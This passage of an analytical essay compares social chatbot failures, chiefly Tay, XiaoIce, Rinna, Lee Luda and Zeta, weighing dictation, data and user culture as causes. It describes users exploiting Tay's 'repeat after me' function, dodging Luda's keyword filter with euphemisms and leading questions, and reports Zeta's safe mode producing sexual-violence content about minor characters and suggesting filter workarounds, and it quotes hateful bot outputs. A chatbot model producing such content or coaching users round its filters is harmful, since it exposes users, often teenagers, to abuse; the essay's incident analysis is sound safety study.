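That tweet answered a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay wrote, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The conversation had been unremarkable until then. The Verge lists other unprompted replies that contradict each other. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer and had also said it loved feminism. It called the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner a hero and a beautiful woman, but denied in another tweet that she was a woman.

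These replies show that dictation doesn't explain every offensive post, but they don't show that Tay learned from its users that day. Microsoft had built it from public data, and any large collection of public posts contains both hatred of feminism and enthusiasm for it. A program that picks or composes sentences from such a collection would contradict itself in this way. The Gervais tweet reads as if the program had joined related names and topics in a sentence pattern without checking whether the result was true. It could have done this on the morning of the launch, before users had taught it anything.

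When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" with an emoji of clapping hands, according to New America. The same words would be harmless in a conversation about a film plot, but the question made them Holocaust denial. A program that matches replies to the form of a question, regardless of its subject, can produce such answers even from data that contains nothing offensive.

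The best evidence from inside Microsoft that Tay learned from users is the review Horvitz ordered after the failure. According to Vanian, the staff quickly found that the team had overlooked basic practices. Simpler chatbots usually had lists of forbidden words, while Tay had no safeguards on the kind of data it would absorb and build on. This implies that Tay could absorb users' language, but it doesn't show that any particular tweet came from something Tay had absorbed.

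Reports about Tay's filters also conflict. Ingram (2016) wrote that Tay had no automatic filters for offensive terms, and Public Radio Tulsa's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) noted that it apparently lacked a list of blocked words. Yet Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and Lee wrote of a lot of filtering. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the filters covered certain topics and swear words but not what users fed into the bot or what the repeat function sent out. A vulgarity filter could miss a sentence praising Hitler if it contained no swear words.

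It would be good evidence of learning if Tay had written new hateful replies to users who had fed it nothing, and had done so more often as the day went on. Checking this would require all 96,000 tweets, with their times and the messages they answered. The blogger had only screenshots, which users had chosen because they were shocking, along with the threads and some copies in Google's cache. Snopes reports that Tay's account was closed to the public by 31 March. His failure to find reused text is therefore only weak evidence against learning.

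On the public evidence, dictation accounts for most of the worst posts that anyone has been able to check. Tay's original data and its clumsy way of choosing or composing replies are enough to explain the known exceptions. Learning within the day may have added to them, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it did. Even so, learning became the standard explanation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, describes the tweets in its entry for Tay (*Incident 6*) as "generated by the bot", lists Tay's data as "Twitter users' input", and doesn't mention dictation there.

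### What Microsoft did not disclose

Lee didn't explain in his apology what the critical oversight was, as Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Microsoft never publicly confirmed that the vulnerability was the repeat function, or said why the function existed. BuzzFeed News calls it a game, which would mean Microsoft had put it there for users to enjoy. The blogger guessed that it was a tool developers had used for early tests and forgotten to remove. If it was a game, the testers presumably knew about it and failed to imagine what a hostile person would do with it, whereas a leftover tool would mean the team hadn't properly checked what it was releasing.

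Microsoft also did not publish how Tay learned, including whether one user's words could reach another user on the same day. It described the training material only as public data that it had cleaned and filtered. Outsiders don't know who took part in the user studies, whether any tester tried to break the bot, or how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it nearly impossible to determine exactly what had gone wrong, and Microsoft has not since released the logs needed to do so.

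The most important unknown for a comparison with China is how much Tay and XiaoIce had in common. Smith wrote as if they were one bot with two names. Lee's phrase "an AI like this" suggests only that they were similar. If Tay had its own code, data and functions, XiaoIce's record came from a different program as well as different users.

### Would a perfect record in China have exposed the flaw?

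Even if XiaoIce had served tens of millions of people for two years without one offensive reply, on the dictation account it would have needed the same repeat function as Tay for that record to reveal anything about Tay's. Nothing Microsoft has published suggests that it had one. Without it, neither a longer record nor more hostile users could have exposed a fault in that function.

XiaoIce could have had the same "repeat after me" function as Tay, with thousands of users aware of it, and still have kept a perfect record. Among so many users, someone would probably have typed the Chinese for "repeat after me" and discovered the function. But a bot that repeats a silly sentence in a private chat is harmless, and the user has no reason to complain. The function causes a scandal when people dictate hatred to a bot that posts it in public under a large company's name.

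XiaoIce's record is more relevant if Tay learned its offensive sentences from users, because XiaoIce had also learned from its users, though as far as anyone knows no crowd had tried to teach it hatred. If the sentences came from Tay's original data, the record is least useful, because XiaoIce's store of Chinese conversations can't show what was in a collection of American posts.

On any of these accounts, even a perfect record would not have revealed the flaw, but a different kind of check could have done so with little effort. Twitter and 4chan users, who had no list of Tay's functions, took about six hours from the first thread to discover the repeat function. A tester with such a list and instructions to make Tay say something terrible would not have had to search. New America quotes the game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, as saying that by 2016 designers should be asking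 "how could this be used to hurt someone". A function that posts any text on request could fairly obviously be used that way.

Tay's brief return supports the view that Microsoft's own checks were weak. On 30 March, a week after Tay's first public failure, the company put the unfinished bot back online by mistake during testing. Fortune (2016) reports that Tay got into a loop with itself and several other accounts and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. This second failure did not require hostile users. It came from a fault in how Microsoft released software, and XiaoIce's popularity in China was no evidence that Microsoft's release process was sound.

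Microsoft's later practice suggests it drew a similar conclusion. Zo, Tay's American successor, was at first available only by invitation on the messaging service Kik, according to a 2016 report listed in the AI Incident Database. Horvitz told Vanian that the company now released its bots slowly and watched how they behaved as the number of users grew. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics, race and religion. Zo still called the Koran "very violent" in its early months, and Microsoft had to adjust it again.

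## What happened to Lee Luda, and what had its makers expected?

Unlike Microsoft, Scatter Lab had no popular earlier chatbot whose good behaviour could have reassured it. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yun, wrote during the scandal that he had expected people to abuse Lee Luda, and the company had tested the bot for about six months before launch. Users' sexual abuse of Luda and the bot's hateful replies still led to its suspension. People also complained that the bot was revealing details from strangers' private messages.

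### Twenty days on Facebook Messenger

Luda went online on 23 December 2020 and quickly became popular with teenagers. In *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, Choi reports that by early January it had more than 320,000 users, and about 210,000 people were talking to it each day. Choi also reports that 85 percent of users were in their teens and 12 percent in their twenties, and that there were 70 million conversations. That is more than 200 per user, so a "conversation" here probably means a short exchange rather than a whole session.

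Sources differ on the final number of users. Pulse News' *Korea’s controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) gives 400,000, while Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) gives more than 750,000. Kim later said 820,000, which is probably the best figure because the company could count its own users.

For a little over two weeks, Luda appeared from the outside to have a safe record. On Friday 8 January, it became widely known that members of an online community were treating the bot as a sexual object. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* describes them asking each other how far it would go and sharing tips for getting it there. Pulse News identifies the people sharing tips as male. Scatter Lab had blocked sexual words, so some users switched to euphemisms. These users had presumably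 started some time before anyone reported on them, in chats nobody else could see.

Kim answered questions on the company's blog the same day. On Saturday Lee Jae-woong, founder of the web portal Daum and former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, posted a screenshot in which Luda expressed disgust at lesbians, and called for Scatter Lab to suspend the service. Other screenshots showed hateful replies about Black, disabled and trans people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). The bot also called the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport disgusting, according to Lee's Korea Times article.

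By Sunday there was a third complaint, about privacy. Scatter Lab also ran a dating-advice app, and people who had given it their KakaoTalk messages realized that the company had used those messages to build Luda. Some said the bot's replies included real names and bank account numbers. A hashtag campaign demanded an end to the service. On Monday 11 January Scatter Lab apologized for the discriminatory remarks and announced the suspension. Four days later it decided to discard Luda's database and the model trained for it.

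### What Scatter Lab expected and tested

Scatter Lab knew a lot about how young Koreans write to each other, but it is much less clear what it knew about how strangers treat a chatbot. Two of its earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, had collected the KakaoTalk messages. Users of Science of Love, which launched in 2016, submitted their chats with a partner to find out how much affection they had for each other. They had no reason to attack the app, and it had no persona to insult, so even years of trouble-free use would have been almost no evidence of how people would treat Luda.

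Scatter Lab had also worked on chatbots before Luda. Yoon's slides trace Luda to a project called Pingpong and mention a language model for small talk that the company trained in 2019. But nobody has documented a period of safe public use for Pingpong or any other Scatter Lab bot before Luda. So the case can't show, as Tay's might, that a good record with one group of users failed to carry over to another.

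In his blog post of 8 January, Kim wrote that the company's experience with earlier services had made it quite obvious that people would behave unacceptably towards AI. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that he also saw no big difference in this between male and female users, or between bots with male and female personas. He did not name the services or give any rates. If his account is right, Scatter Lab had learned from its earlier services to expect this behaviour.

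But the preparations Kim described were modest. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords and expressions before the launch, and while the service ran it kept adding ones it had missed. Kim planned to use hostile attacks to train the AI, with the first results due within the first quarter of 2021. The company had therefore left part of its defence against an attack it foresaw until after the attack, and was relying on its first users to supply the examples.

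In August 2021 Kim said in *[INTERVIEW] Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021) that the blocked words came from a pilot in which some 2,000 people tried the bot over about six months. The company picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations and stopped Luda from using them. Kim called this "insufficient", because 820,000 people then talked to the bot and there were so many ways to get it to make discriminatory remarks.

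A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that one user in 5,000 is both willing and inventive enough to find a new way around the filter. The chance that a random group of 2,000 testers includes no such person is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.67,$$

whereas 820,000 users would include about 164 of them. One is enough if that person posts instructions. The one in 5,000 is invented, and the assumption of a random group is generous to the test, since people who agree to help a startup with an unfinished product are probably friendlier than the public. Kim didn't say how the company had chosen its testers or whether it had asked any of them to attack the bot.

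More testers of the same kind would have helped only slowly. A list of words taken from conversations covers only what those people happened to say, and people use euphemisms to avoid the words on such lists. Jeon Chang-bae, then chair of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, told The Korea Times in January that the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before the release. Kim later said they had run a fairly long beta test. A few people trying to break the bot for a week might have taught the company more than 2,000 testers did by chatting with it for six months.

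In his January statement, Kim also said that Luda was not repeating Tay's story, because it would not immediately learn from its conversations with users. According to Choi, he thought Tay had failed by learning directly from people, and he planned to have human labellers first mark what was acceptable. This was a sensible precaution against users corrupting the bot, but the original data could already contain hateful sentences.

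### Three failures with different causes

The sexual abuse, the hateful replies and the leaked details need to be considered separately, because only the sexual abuse required hostile users. Many reports treated all three as one story of a chatbot that went wrong.

In the sexual conversations, users set out to get replies that the company had tried to block. Several accounts call this training the bot. Lee's article reports that users told each other how they had "trained" Luda to say such things, and The Korea Herald's headline text says users taught it hate speech. If Kim was right about the learning, this was not training in the technical sense. Scatter Lab's blog, quoted in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, explains that the algorithm looked for the best response to the context. A user could therefore build up a suggestive context in words that the filter allowed, and the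 program would pick replies to match, but this would not carry over to the next user's conversation.

We don't know how common this abuse was. The chats were private, so the public evidence is mainly what abusers chose to show off. A few hundred very active users could have produced all of it, or it could have been a small sample of what tens of thousands were doing. Scatter Lab had the logs and could have estimated the number.

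The hateful replies had a different origin. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the privacy regulator found that Luda picked its answers from stored messages. This matters for the comparison with Tay because a program that can send only stored sentences can't post whatever a user dictates, so a trick like "repeat after me" would not have worked on Luda. And if nothing from the new conversations was added to the stored messages, Luda's users could not have put the hatred there. The finding is good evidence because the regulator had no interest in protecting users from blame. Kim's own statement also supports the finding, even though it leaves the company responsible.

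Users still partly shaped Luda's replies through their questions. In the screenshot that Lee Jae-woong posted, a user asks why Luda disliked lesbians, which takes the dislike for granted. A program that searches for a fitting reply will then tend to find one that explains a dislike. The stored message may have been about something else and become hateful only as an answer to that question, as with Tay's "It was made up". Cleaning the data would have removed openly hateful messages but missed those that were harmless until the program reused them.

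Kim made a similar point in the August interview, noting that "I don't like that person" can be discriminatory or not depending on the circumstances. This helps explain the failure, which was predictable from the size of the database. If only one message in 100,000 could serve as a hateful answer to some question, a database of 100 million messages would contain 1,000 of them. With 820,000 people asking questions, users were very likely to retrieve a few, even without any hostile intent.

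The third failure, the leaked personal details, depended least on how people used the bot. Scatter Lab had an algorithm to erase real names, but it admitted, according to Yonhap, that some had remained, depending on the context. The company maintained that it had removed sensitive details and, according to Asia Economy, claimed that nothing in the database could identify anyone. The regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used to train its models. The company's claim about the database and the regulator's finding could both be true, because the database of replies differed from the training data, but the company's assurances went beyond what it had done.

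It is hard to tell how much personal information Luda itself revealed. In August Kim said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were either manipulated or pixelated. He was talking about personal information, so he seems to have meant the alleged leaks. But a pixelated screenshot could still be genuine, since anyone who finds a real bank account number in a chat should cover it before posting. Kim's count leaves at least one screenshot that he did not dismiss and an unknown number that outsiders cannot check.

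A better documented leak occurred on the code-sharing site GitHub, separately from the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had AI models posted there, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that contained 22 first names and 34 locations. The messages had been public for more than a year when Luda launched, and even hostile testing of the chatbot would not have found them.

The complaint about consent also did not depend on what Luda wrote. People had given their chats to a dating-advice app whose terms mentioned "new service development", and in April 2021 the regulator decided that this wasn't enough to establish consent. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) on the company for eight violations of privacy law. The offensive remarks had caused most of the outrage, but the official investigation concerned the data, as the title of *Scatter Lab investigated,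 but not for odd messages* (Chea, 2021) indicates.

### Users or company?

Before the suspension, Lee Jae-woong wrote that the company was a bigger problem than the users who abused Luda, because it had offered a service that fell short of what society had agreed on. Even if Scatter Lab had not foreseen the misuse, he argued, it should have filtered out discrimination and hatred from the start, and correcting biased data was its job. He rejected any attempt to shift responsibility onto the software or the training data. He proposed that the company suspend the service, have it audited for discrimination and hatred, and then resume it.

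This seems to me the right explanation of what caused the hateful replies, because the company chose the messages, built the program that reused them, and released it.

The users who asked leading questions exposed the problem, but they did not write the answers. Kim's blog post also strengthens the criticism, because Lee Jae-woong was willing to accept that the company had not foreseen the misuse, but Kim had just said that it had.

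Responsibility for the sexual abuse is harder to assign. Users did it deliberately, and some taught others how. Jeon held the company fundamentally responsible for launching an ill-prepared service, but he also wanted schools to teach young people about the misuse of technology. Lee Jae-woong thought the company had made the abuse more likely by giving Luda the persona of a 20-year-old woman. He wrote that women of that age are easily targeted for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender.

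Kim gave two answers to this. In January he said that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and had finished the female one first. In August he objected to the idea that men in their thirties had designed an obedient young woman, and said that Luda's developers were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights. This may well be true, but a persona can attract harassment whatever its designers intended. Kim's claim that people abuse male and female bots alike would be a proper reply to Lee Jae-woong if Kim had published the numbers behind it.

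Namgung Hoon, the chief executive of Kakao Games, wrote that Luda was not guilty of embodying the prejudices of the young generation. He also worried that the government would hold back a young industry with irrelevant rules. His account of where Luda's sentences came from is fair, but it doesn't follow that a company may send them to several hundred thousand teenagers.

The suspension also took Luda away from users who valued it. Kim said that users had written to the company afterward, including one who said Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their own parents had not. As a chief executive planning a relaunch, Kim had every reason to pick out such letters, but the abusers were still only some of the 820,000 users.

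### What changed in Luda 2.0

The version that Scatter Lab released in October 2022 addressed all three failures, though not equally well.

The largest changes concerned privacy. The company discarded the old database and model, asked the users of Science of Love for consent again and replaced identifying details in the new data. The new Luda also composed its own replies instead of sending sentences people had written. For example, Kim said that if the data contained "I'm still doing this", the new Luda might write "I'm working hard". This makes a bot much less likely to reproduce a stranger's message word for word, although a network can sometimes memorize parts of its training data.

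Composing new sentences does less to prevent hateful replies, because a network that has learned from hostile text can produce new hostile sentences. The company relied on labelling to deal with this problem. Kim said that three people would check whether each item of data was discriminatory, following guidelines based on government rules and research on AI ethics. He admitted that even scholars could not settle what counts as discrimination. The high share of safe replies in Scatter Lab's sample before the launch suggests that the new version did well in typical conversations.

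According to Lee's 2022 article in Asia Economy, the company introduced the new abuse detection and penalties after announcing a chatbot ethics checklist with the Ministry of Science and ICT and two public institutes. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) treats the checklist as the centre of the company's ethical response, but the penalties were the larger change in practice. The first Luda had tried to block words, whereas the second could also penalise users who kept looking for words that weren't blocked.

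Luda 2.0 did not cause a second scandal on the scale of the first. Scatter Lab says Luda has had over one billion conversations in total, with about 2 million users. That is a fairly good record of ordinary use, but the company has moved its main business to a different product, with different risks.

### Zeta and its young users

In spring 2024 Scatter Lab launched Zeta, an app in which people talk to fictional characters and play a part in the story. Users create many of the characters. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the company counted around 900,000 monthly users, 87 percent of them in their teens or twenties and 65 percent female.

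In June 2025, Zeta's users spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on it by one measurement, more than on YouTube or TikTok, and 17.3 hours a month by another. Both figures can be right only if the daily one leaves out days without use, in which case users opened Zeta on about six days a month on average. By February 2026, total use had reached 110 million hours a month, more than twice ChatGPT's in South Korea, according to a lawmaker quoted in Seo (2026), *[2026 국감] 제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*.

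Zeta also learns from its users in a way that the first Luda did not. The app often shows two possible replies for the user to choose between, and Scatter Lab feeds these choices back into the model. The product lead, Jung Ji-su, told Moon that accuracy was not the point and that unpredictability made the app fun. This feedback can cause trouble even when users aren't hostile, because if many of them prefer the more provocative reply, the model will learn to provide it.

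In 2025, journalists found plenty of provocative material in an app open to anyone aged 14 or over. Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* describes a reviewer's encounters with characters who swore freely and a storyline about a hidden camera in a locker room. Moon reports that testers from The Korea Herald could easily nudge one character into exchanges with sexual undertones, though not into explicit pornography. Scatter Lab's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, said she would not call the filters perfect and that no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month.

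The most serious finding came in October 2026. The office of Hwang Jung-a, a member of parliament, tested Zeta's "safe mode", the setting for teenagers and for adults who have not verified their age. Kang (2026), in *AI챗봇 미성년 캐릭터 성폭력 묘사에 필터 우회법까지 제시*, reports that the app generated conversations involving sexual violence against characters who were minors. Its filter blocked about 200 messages during the test, but repeated attempts to get around it succeeded in some cases, and the app suggested ways to do so. Hwang's office did not publish the methods.

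Luda's pilot in 2020 had apparently lacked this kind of deliberate attack, which a politician's staff could carry out without a crowd of experts. The 200 blocked messages show that the filter worked much of the time. The failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many messages got through, but even a low rate is unacceptable for material of this kind. Scatter Lab said it took the matter seriously. It tightened its detection, introduced escalating restrictions for users who repeatedly try to produce harmful content, and promised monthly tests by people trying to break the safeguards.

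According to data the company gave Hwang, Zeta had 1.48 million monthly users in late September 2026, and about a quarter of them (380,000) were aged 19 or under. But a year earlier, Moon had described the users as mostly teenagers. The mix may have changed, or some teenagers may have entered a false age. The online content regulator has asked chat services to replace self-declared ages with a stronger check, such as verification by mobile phone.

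Scatter Lab plans to limit teenagers to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month by the end of 2026. On 17 November it announced a safety team reporting directly to Kim and assigned half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*. By then the regulator had notified the company that it might classify Zeta as harmful to young people, but had not yet decided. New users had been unable to download the app from Apple's App Store since 7 November, and Scatter Lab said Apple had not told it exactly why.

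## How far does user culture explain the difference?

XiaoIce talked to far more people than Tay or Luda, and for far longer, and no group is known to have tried to corrupt it before March 2016. After Tay failed, many people tried to explain the difference by looking at the users, pointing to Chinese manners, Chinese censorship, or what Chinese audiences object to a bot saying.

The evidence that XiaoIce's and Tay's users differed in manners is weak. Censorship and other rules explain more of the difference between the chatbots, but mainly on politics and sex. The most useful case is Rinna, Microsoft's Japanese chatbot, which seemed harmless until people thought to ask it about Hitler.

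### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that people in China were more likely to want company from a chatbot. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that young people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". Some used it to convince their parents that they were in a relationship. People who want company have little reason to attack the bot that provides it. If this is why users didn't turn on XiaoIce, we would expect Chinese users to rarely provoke bots or each other, or gang up on a target, even where there is no censorship.

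The same essay quotes the best-known argument about censorship, by Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica. Bright thought China's tight control of speech, and the caution of users who fear losing their accounts, "may well protect the bot". Nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, he wrote, because censors would delete the messages. He offered this as an intuition, not a finding. If he was right, abuse should be rare on subjects the censors care about and common on others, and the same people should behave differently out of the censors' reach.

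The third explanation is that standards differ, and XiaoIce may have said things that would have caused a scandal in the United States but did not in China. If so, we would expect its published replies to include some that Americans would find unacceptable, and we would expect Chinese platforms to punish replies that Americans would find harmless.

These explanations affect different parts of the same sum. Let $N$ be the number of replies a bot sends, $h$ the share that go to hostile users and $b$ the failure rate under attack, as before. Let $v$ be the share of those bad replies that become known and that people treat as unacceptable. Leaving aside failures in ordinary use, the number of known failures is

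$$K = N\,h\,b\,v.$$

Gentler users would lower $h$, and more tolerant standards would lower $v$. Censorship could lower all three factors by deterring hostile users, deleting their messages before the bot learns from them, and removing the screenshots. A safe record shows only that $K$ is small, not which factors made it small. For the same number of replies, one country would have one sixty-fourth as many known failures as another if $h$, $b$ and $v$ were each a quarter as large, or if $h$ alone were one sixty-fourth as large.

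### What Chinese censors deleted

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts provide the best evidence on what censors removed. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,000. About 13 percent of all posts disappeared.

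They then looked at 87 bursts, sudden surges of discussion about an event, and compared the share of posts deleted during a burst with the share deleted at other times. When the event could lead to collective action, such as a protest, the share was 27 percentage points higher on average during the burst. For government policy and other news, it was slightly lower than usual. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of censors, but they were no more likely to delete a post because it attacked the state or its leaders, even viciously. They did delete a false rumour that iodine in salt protects people from radiation, which had nothing to do with the government but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

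Bright's example, Tiananmen, fits these results because it was a protest. His broader claim that censors keep everything ideologically appropriate fits them less well. Racial abuse was not one of the study's five kinds of event, so the results don't show directly how censors treated it. If King and colleagues are right about the censors' aim, censors would remove abuse that might bring people onto the streets and leave much of the rest. They would probably leave alone a crowd playing a prank on a chatbot. Sexual baiting is different because censors also targeted pornography.

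Deletion may also have been too slow to protect XiaoIce. Censors read and removed posts by hand, mostly within 24 hours, but the attack on Tay lasted only hours, and a similar one could be over before a censor reached it. Automatic keyword blocking works at once, but users got around it with words that sound alike in Chinese, such as "river crab" for "harmonious", from the official slogan "harmonious society".

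The study covers blogs and forums, but not private messages, where XiaoIce had most of its conversations, or short posts like those on Weibo. It also could not measure self-censorship, which King and colleagues count among its most important omissions. Bright argued that censors delete messages and that users hold back. The study weakens the first claim but does not test the second.

Platforms were so nervous about XiaoIce partly because the government holds each site responsible for what appears on it and can fine the site or shut it down. Such a company may leave a user's political joke alone but remove a bot that makes the same joke to anyone who asks, as Tencent did in 2017.

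### Do Chinese users organize against a target?

On 20 January 2016, two months before Tay's launch, members of a Chinese message board called Diba flooded the Facebook page of Tsai Ing-wen, who had just won Taiwan's presidential election. They were reacting to a quarrel over Chou Tzuyu, a Taiwanese pop singer who had held Taiwan's flag in a video and then apologized for it. Diba began in 2004 as a place to make fun of a footballer, and by 2016 it had more than 20 million members.

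Global Voices' *Chinese Netizens Climb Over the Great Firewall* (2016) describes the preparations. The organizers formed six teams to post, study the targets, recruit, make standard comments and pictures, translate, and report opponents to Facebook. China blocks Facebook, so everyone needed software to get around the block. Participants had written instructions not to curse, and to post slowly so that Facebook wouldn't suspend their accounts. Anyone who lost an account could buy another online.

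Huang (2016), in *Chinese Netizens Flood Tsai Ing-Wen’s Facebook Page with Anti-Taiwan Independence Posts*, reports that the latest post on Tsai's page drew more than 35,000 comments in five hours. Statistics from the messaging service where the participants organized suggest that there were at least 4,000 of them, over 60 percent born in 1990 or later. So while XiaoIce had a good reputation, young Chinese internet users could pick a target on a foreign platform, share methods and overwhelm it. They had also planned for the loss of accounts, one of the penalties that Bright thought deterred bad behavior, although losing a spare Facebook account is much less serious than trouble with the authorities at home.

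The campaign is weaker evidence of what Chinese users would do against official wishes. Global Voices thought it unlikely to have happened without the authorities' tacit approval, though the propaganda department soon told the media to tone down its coverage. Yang and Chen (2017), in *Diba Expedition to Facebook*, studied over 26,000 of the comments, 400 of them closely. They suggest that the government and public accepted the campaign because it had little effect offline, stayed under control and repeated the government's position. But Diba's members had also joined in flooding other Chinese boards with posts in 2007 and 2013, during quarrels over pop stars and football, with no patriotic cause to protect them.

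The organizers wanted participants to be civil as a tactic. One organizer, aged 21, told Huang that they hoped to leave the Taiwanese with a "peaceful, friendly" image of a great nation. Some participants posted pictures of food and scenery. Others wrote "Your mainland father will fix you", or worse. Some Taiwanese users posed as mainlanders and tried to trick the visitors into cursing at a politician who favoured unification. Global Voices reported that people on both sides had fun.

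Everyday trolling was common in China too. De Seta (2013) watched several Chinese sites and found trolling "all the time", but when he described examples to Chinese friends, they had no single word for it. They would call one person a spammer and another an idiot, or say that someone was "fishing" or looking for trouble. In one case he followed, a user of a World of Warcraft board posted self-portraits after two in the morning and teased other users about whether the poster was male or female. The thread ran to more than twenty pages within an hour. These are one researcher's observations, so they can't tell us whether trolling was more or less common in China than in America. But they show how a foreigner searching for Chinese "trolls" could easily conclude that there were hardly any.

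De Seta also argues that language did more than censorship to keep the Chinese internet separate. At the time, people in China could normally open 4chan and Reddit, but most preferred sites in their own language. The instructions for making Tay repeat things appeared on an English-language board, so a similar trick for XiaoIce would have had to start somewhere else.

None of this explains why nobody attacked XiaoIce as people attacked Tay. Perhaps XiaoIce had given Diba's members no reason to. Their targets had offended them, while XiaoIce mostly flirted and made jokes.

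### Rinna before and after Tay

Microsoft launched Rinna, which had the persona of a high school girl, on the messaging service Line on 31 July 2015. The Japan Times (2015) reports that more than 300,000 people became "friends" with it in the first week and that it drew 15 times the traffic Microsoft expected. Young men across the country declared their love for it. Reporters had noticed similar affection in China, which suggests that the product explains a good deal of it. Ken Sano, a manager at Microsoft, said that users forgave Rinna's strange answers because it was a schoolgirl, and that the strangeness made it more interesting.

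By March 2016 Rinna was also on Twitter, the platform where Tay failed, and it operated in Japan, which doesn't have China's system of censorship. If censorship was what kept XiaoIce out of trouble, Rinna should have been in danger, but its public record up to Tay's launch looked charming. SoraNews24 (2016), an English-language site about Japan, described a bot that talked about anime and complained of hay fever. The site called Rinna more or less the same artificial intelligence as Tay and concluded that each country had got the chatbot it deserved.

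That explanation is a national stereotype drawn from one bot per country. Rinna tweeted its hay fever complaints at the height of the pollen season, and many Japanese readers wondered whether a human operator was behind the account, so the tweets are poor evidence of what the public had taught it. Nobody knows how many people attacked Tay, but even a thousand would have been only about one in 320,000 Americans, too few to reveal much about the country's manners.

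Then the news about Tay reached Japan. Kotaku, a video game site, found that people on Twitter had begun asking Rinna about Hitler, apparently within the previous 24 hours. At first Rinna gave a nonsensical answer about green onions. When one user told it to praise Hitler, it replied that it loved him, and when others asked whether it respected him, it agreed. When another user asked whether it hated him, it replied that it did. Rinna seems to have agreed with whatever users suggested, as Luda later did when a user asked why it disliked lesbians.

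This is about as close to an experiment as these cases come. The country, its user culture, the language, the platform and presumably the program were the same on both days, but people had since read about Tay praising Hitler and wanted to see whether Rinna would do the same. In the notation above, $h$ went up, and $b$ turned out to have been well above zero all along. On 23 March, an observer would have found Rinna's record over months of public use as reassuring as XiaoIce's record over years.

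The evidence is still only a handful of exchanges that someone chose to share. Nobody counted how often Rinna refused, and there is no sign that it had a function like Tay's that would repeat any text on command. The bots also differed. XiaoIce withstood a journalist's small test with messages that people had sent to Tay, so its good record may not have depended entirely on users not sending such messages.

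### Whose idea of failure?

Rinna stayed online, although it made remarks of the kind that led Microsoft to withdraw Tay. Splinter's *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression*, from later in 2016, mentions that Rinna had chatted about Hitler and mocked Microsoft, but describes it as mostly upbeat and friendly.

Comparing Rinna with Tay doesn't show much about whether people in Japan minded such exchanges less. The known Rinna exchanges were few, and users had plainly tried to provoke them. Tay was posting far more, and some of its tweets insulted real people by name. That difference in scale is enough to explain why Microsoft withdrew Tay and kept Rinna.

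There is a good case that Chinese and American standards differ on politics. XiaoIce was reportedly removed from QQ for saying that its "China dream" was to go to America, whereas a similar remark about moving to China would hardly have worried an American chatbot's makers. Standards for sexual language seem closer. Tencent published XiaoIce's lewd replies in 2014 to justify removing it, and an American company would not have wanted its chatbot to send them either.

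For racial abuse, which led to Tay's shutdown, the explanation works only if XiaoIce gave racist replies that Chinese users saw and didn't mind. No such replies are on record. They may exist in private chats, but the one published attempt to provoke them failed, so there is no good reason to assume that XiaoIce was producing them unnoticed.

Chinese platforms seem to have applied a stricter standard to XiaoIce on politics than foreign observers would, so its political record looks cleaner from abroad than it did to them. Its best-documented failure after 2014 was a remark that many American readers would have found funny, and a foreigner who counted only racist outbursts would have missed it.

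People in the same country don't all share one standard. South Korean executives disagreed about Luda, and Weibo users disagreed about XiaoIce's swearing. Whether an operator treats something as a failure depends on whose complaints it has to answer.

### One chatbot in several countries

SimSimi, a South Korean social chatbot that began in 2002, is the closest example of the same bot talking to different groups of users. It serves people in dozens of languages and picks its replies by searching a database of more than 114 million exchanges. Users can also teach it replies directly.

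*User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chin, Lima and colleagues, 2023) compared English-language chats with SimSimi from five countries in 2020 and 2021. The sample was 6,594 short exchanges, each a message that mentioned the pandemic plus the messages before and after it. A program counted emotional words from a standard dictionary. There were too few exchanges from Britain and Canada to test, so the main comparison covers the United States, Malaysia and the Philippines. Negative words made up 1.52 percent of the text from the United States, 1.35 percent from Malaysia and 1.10 percent from the Philippines. American users also used slightly more angry words.

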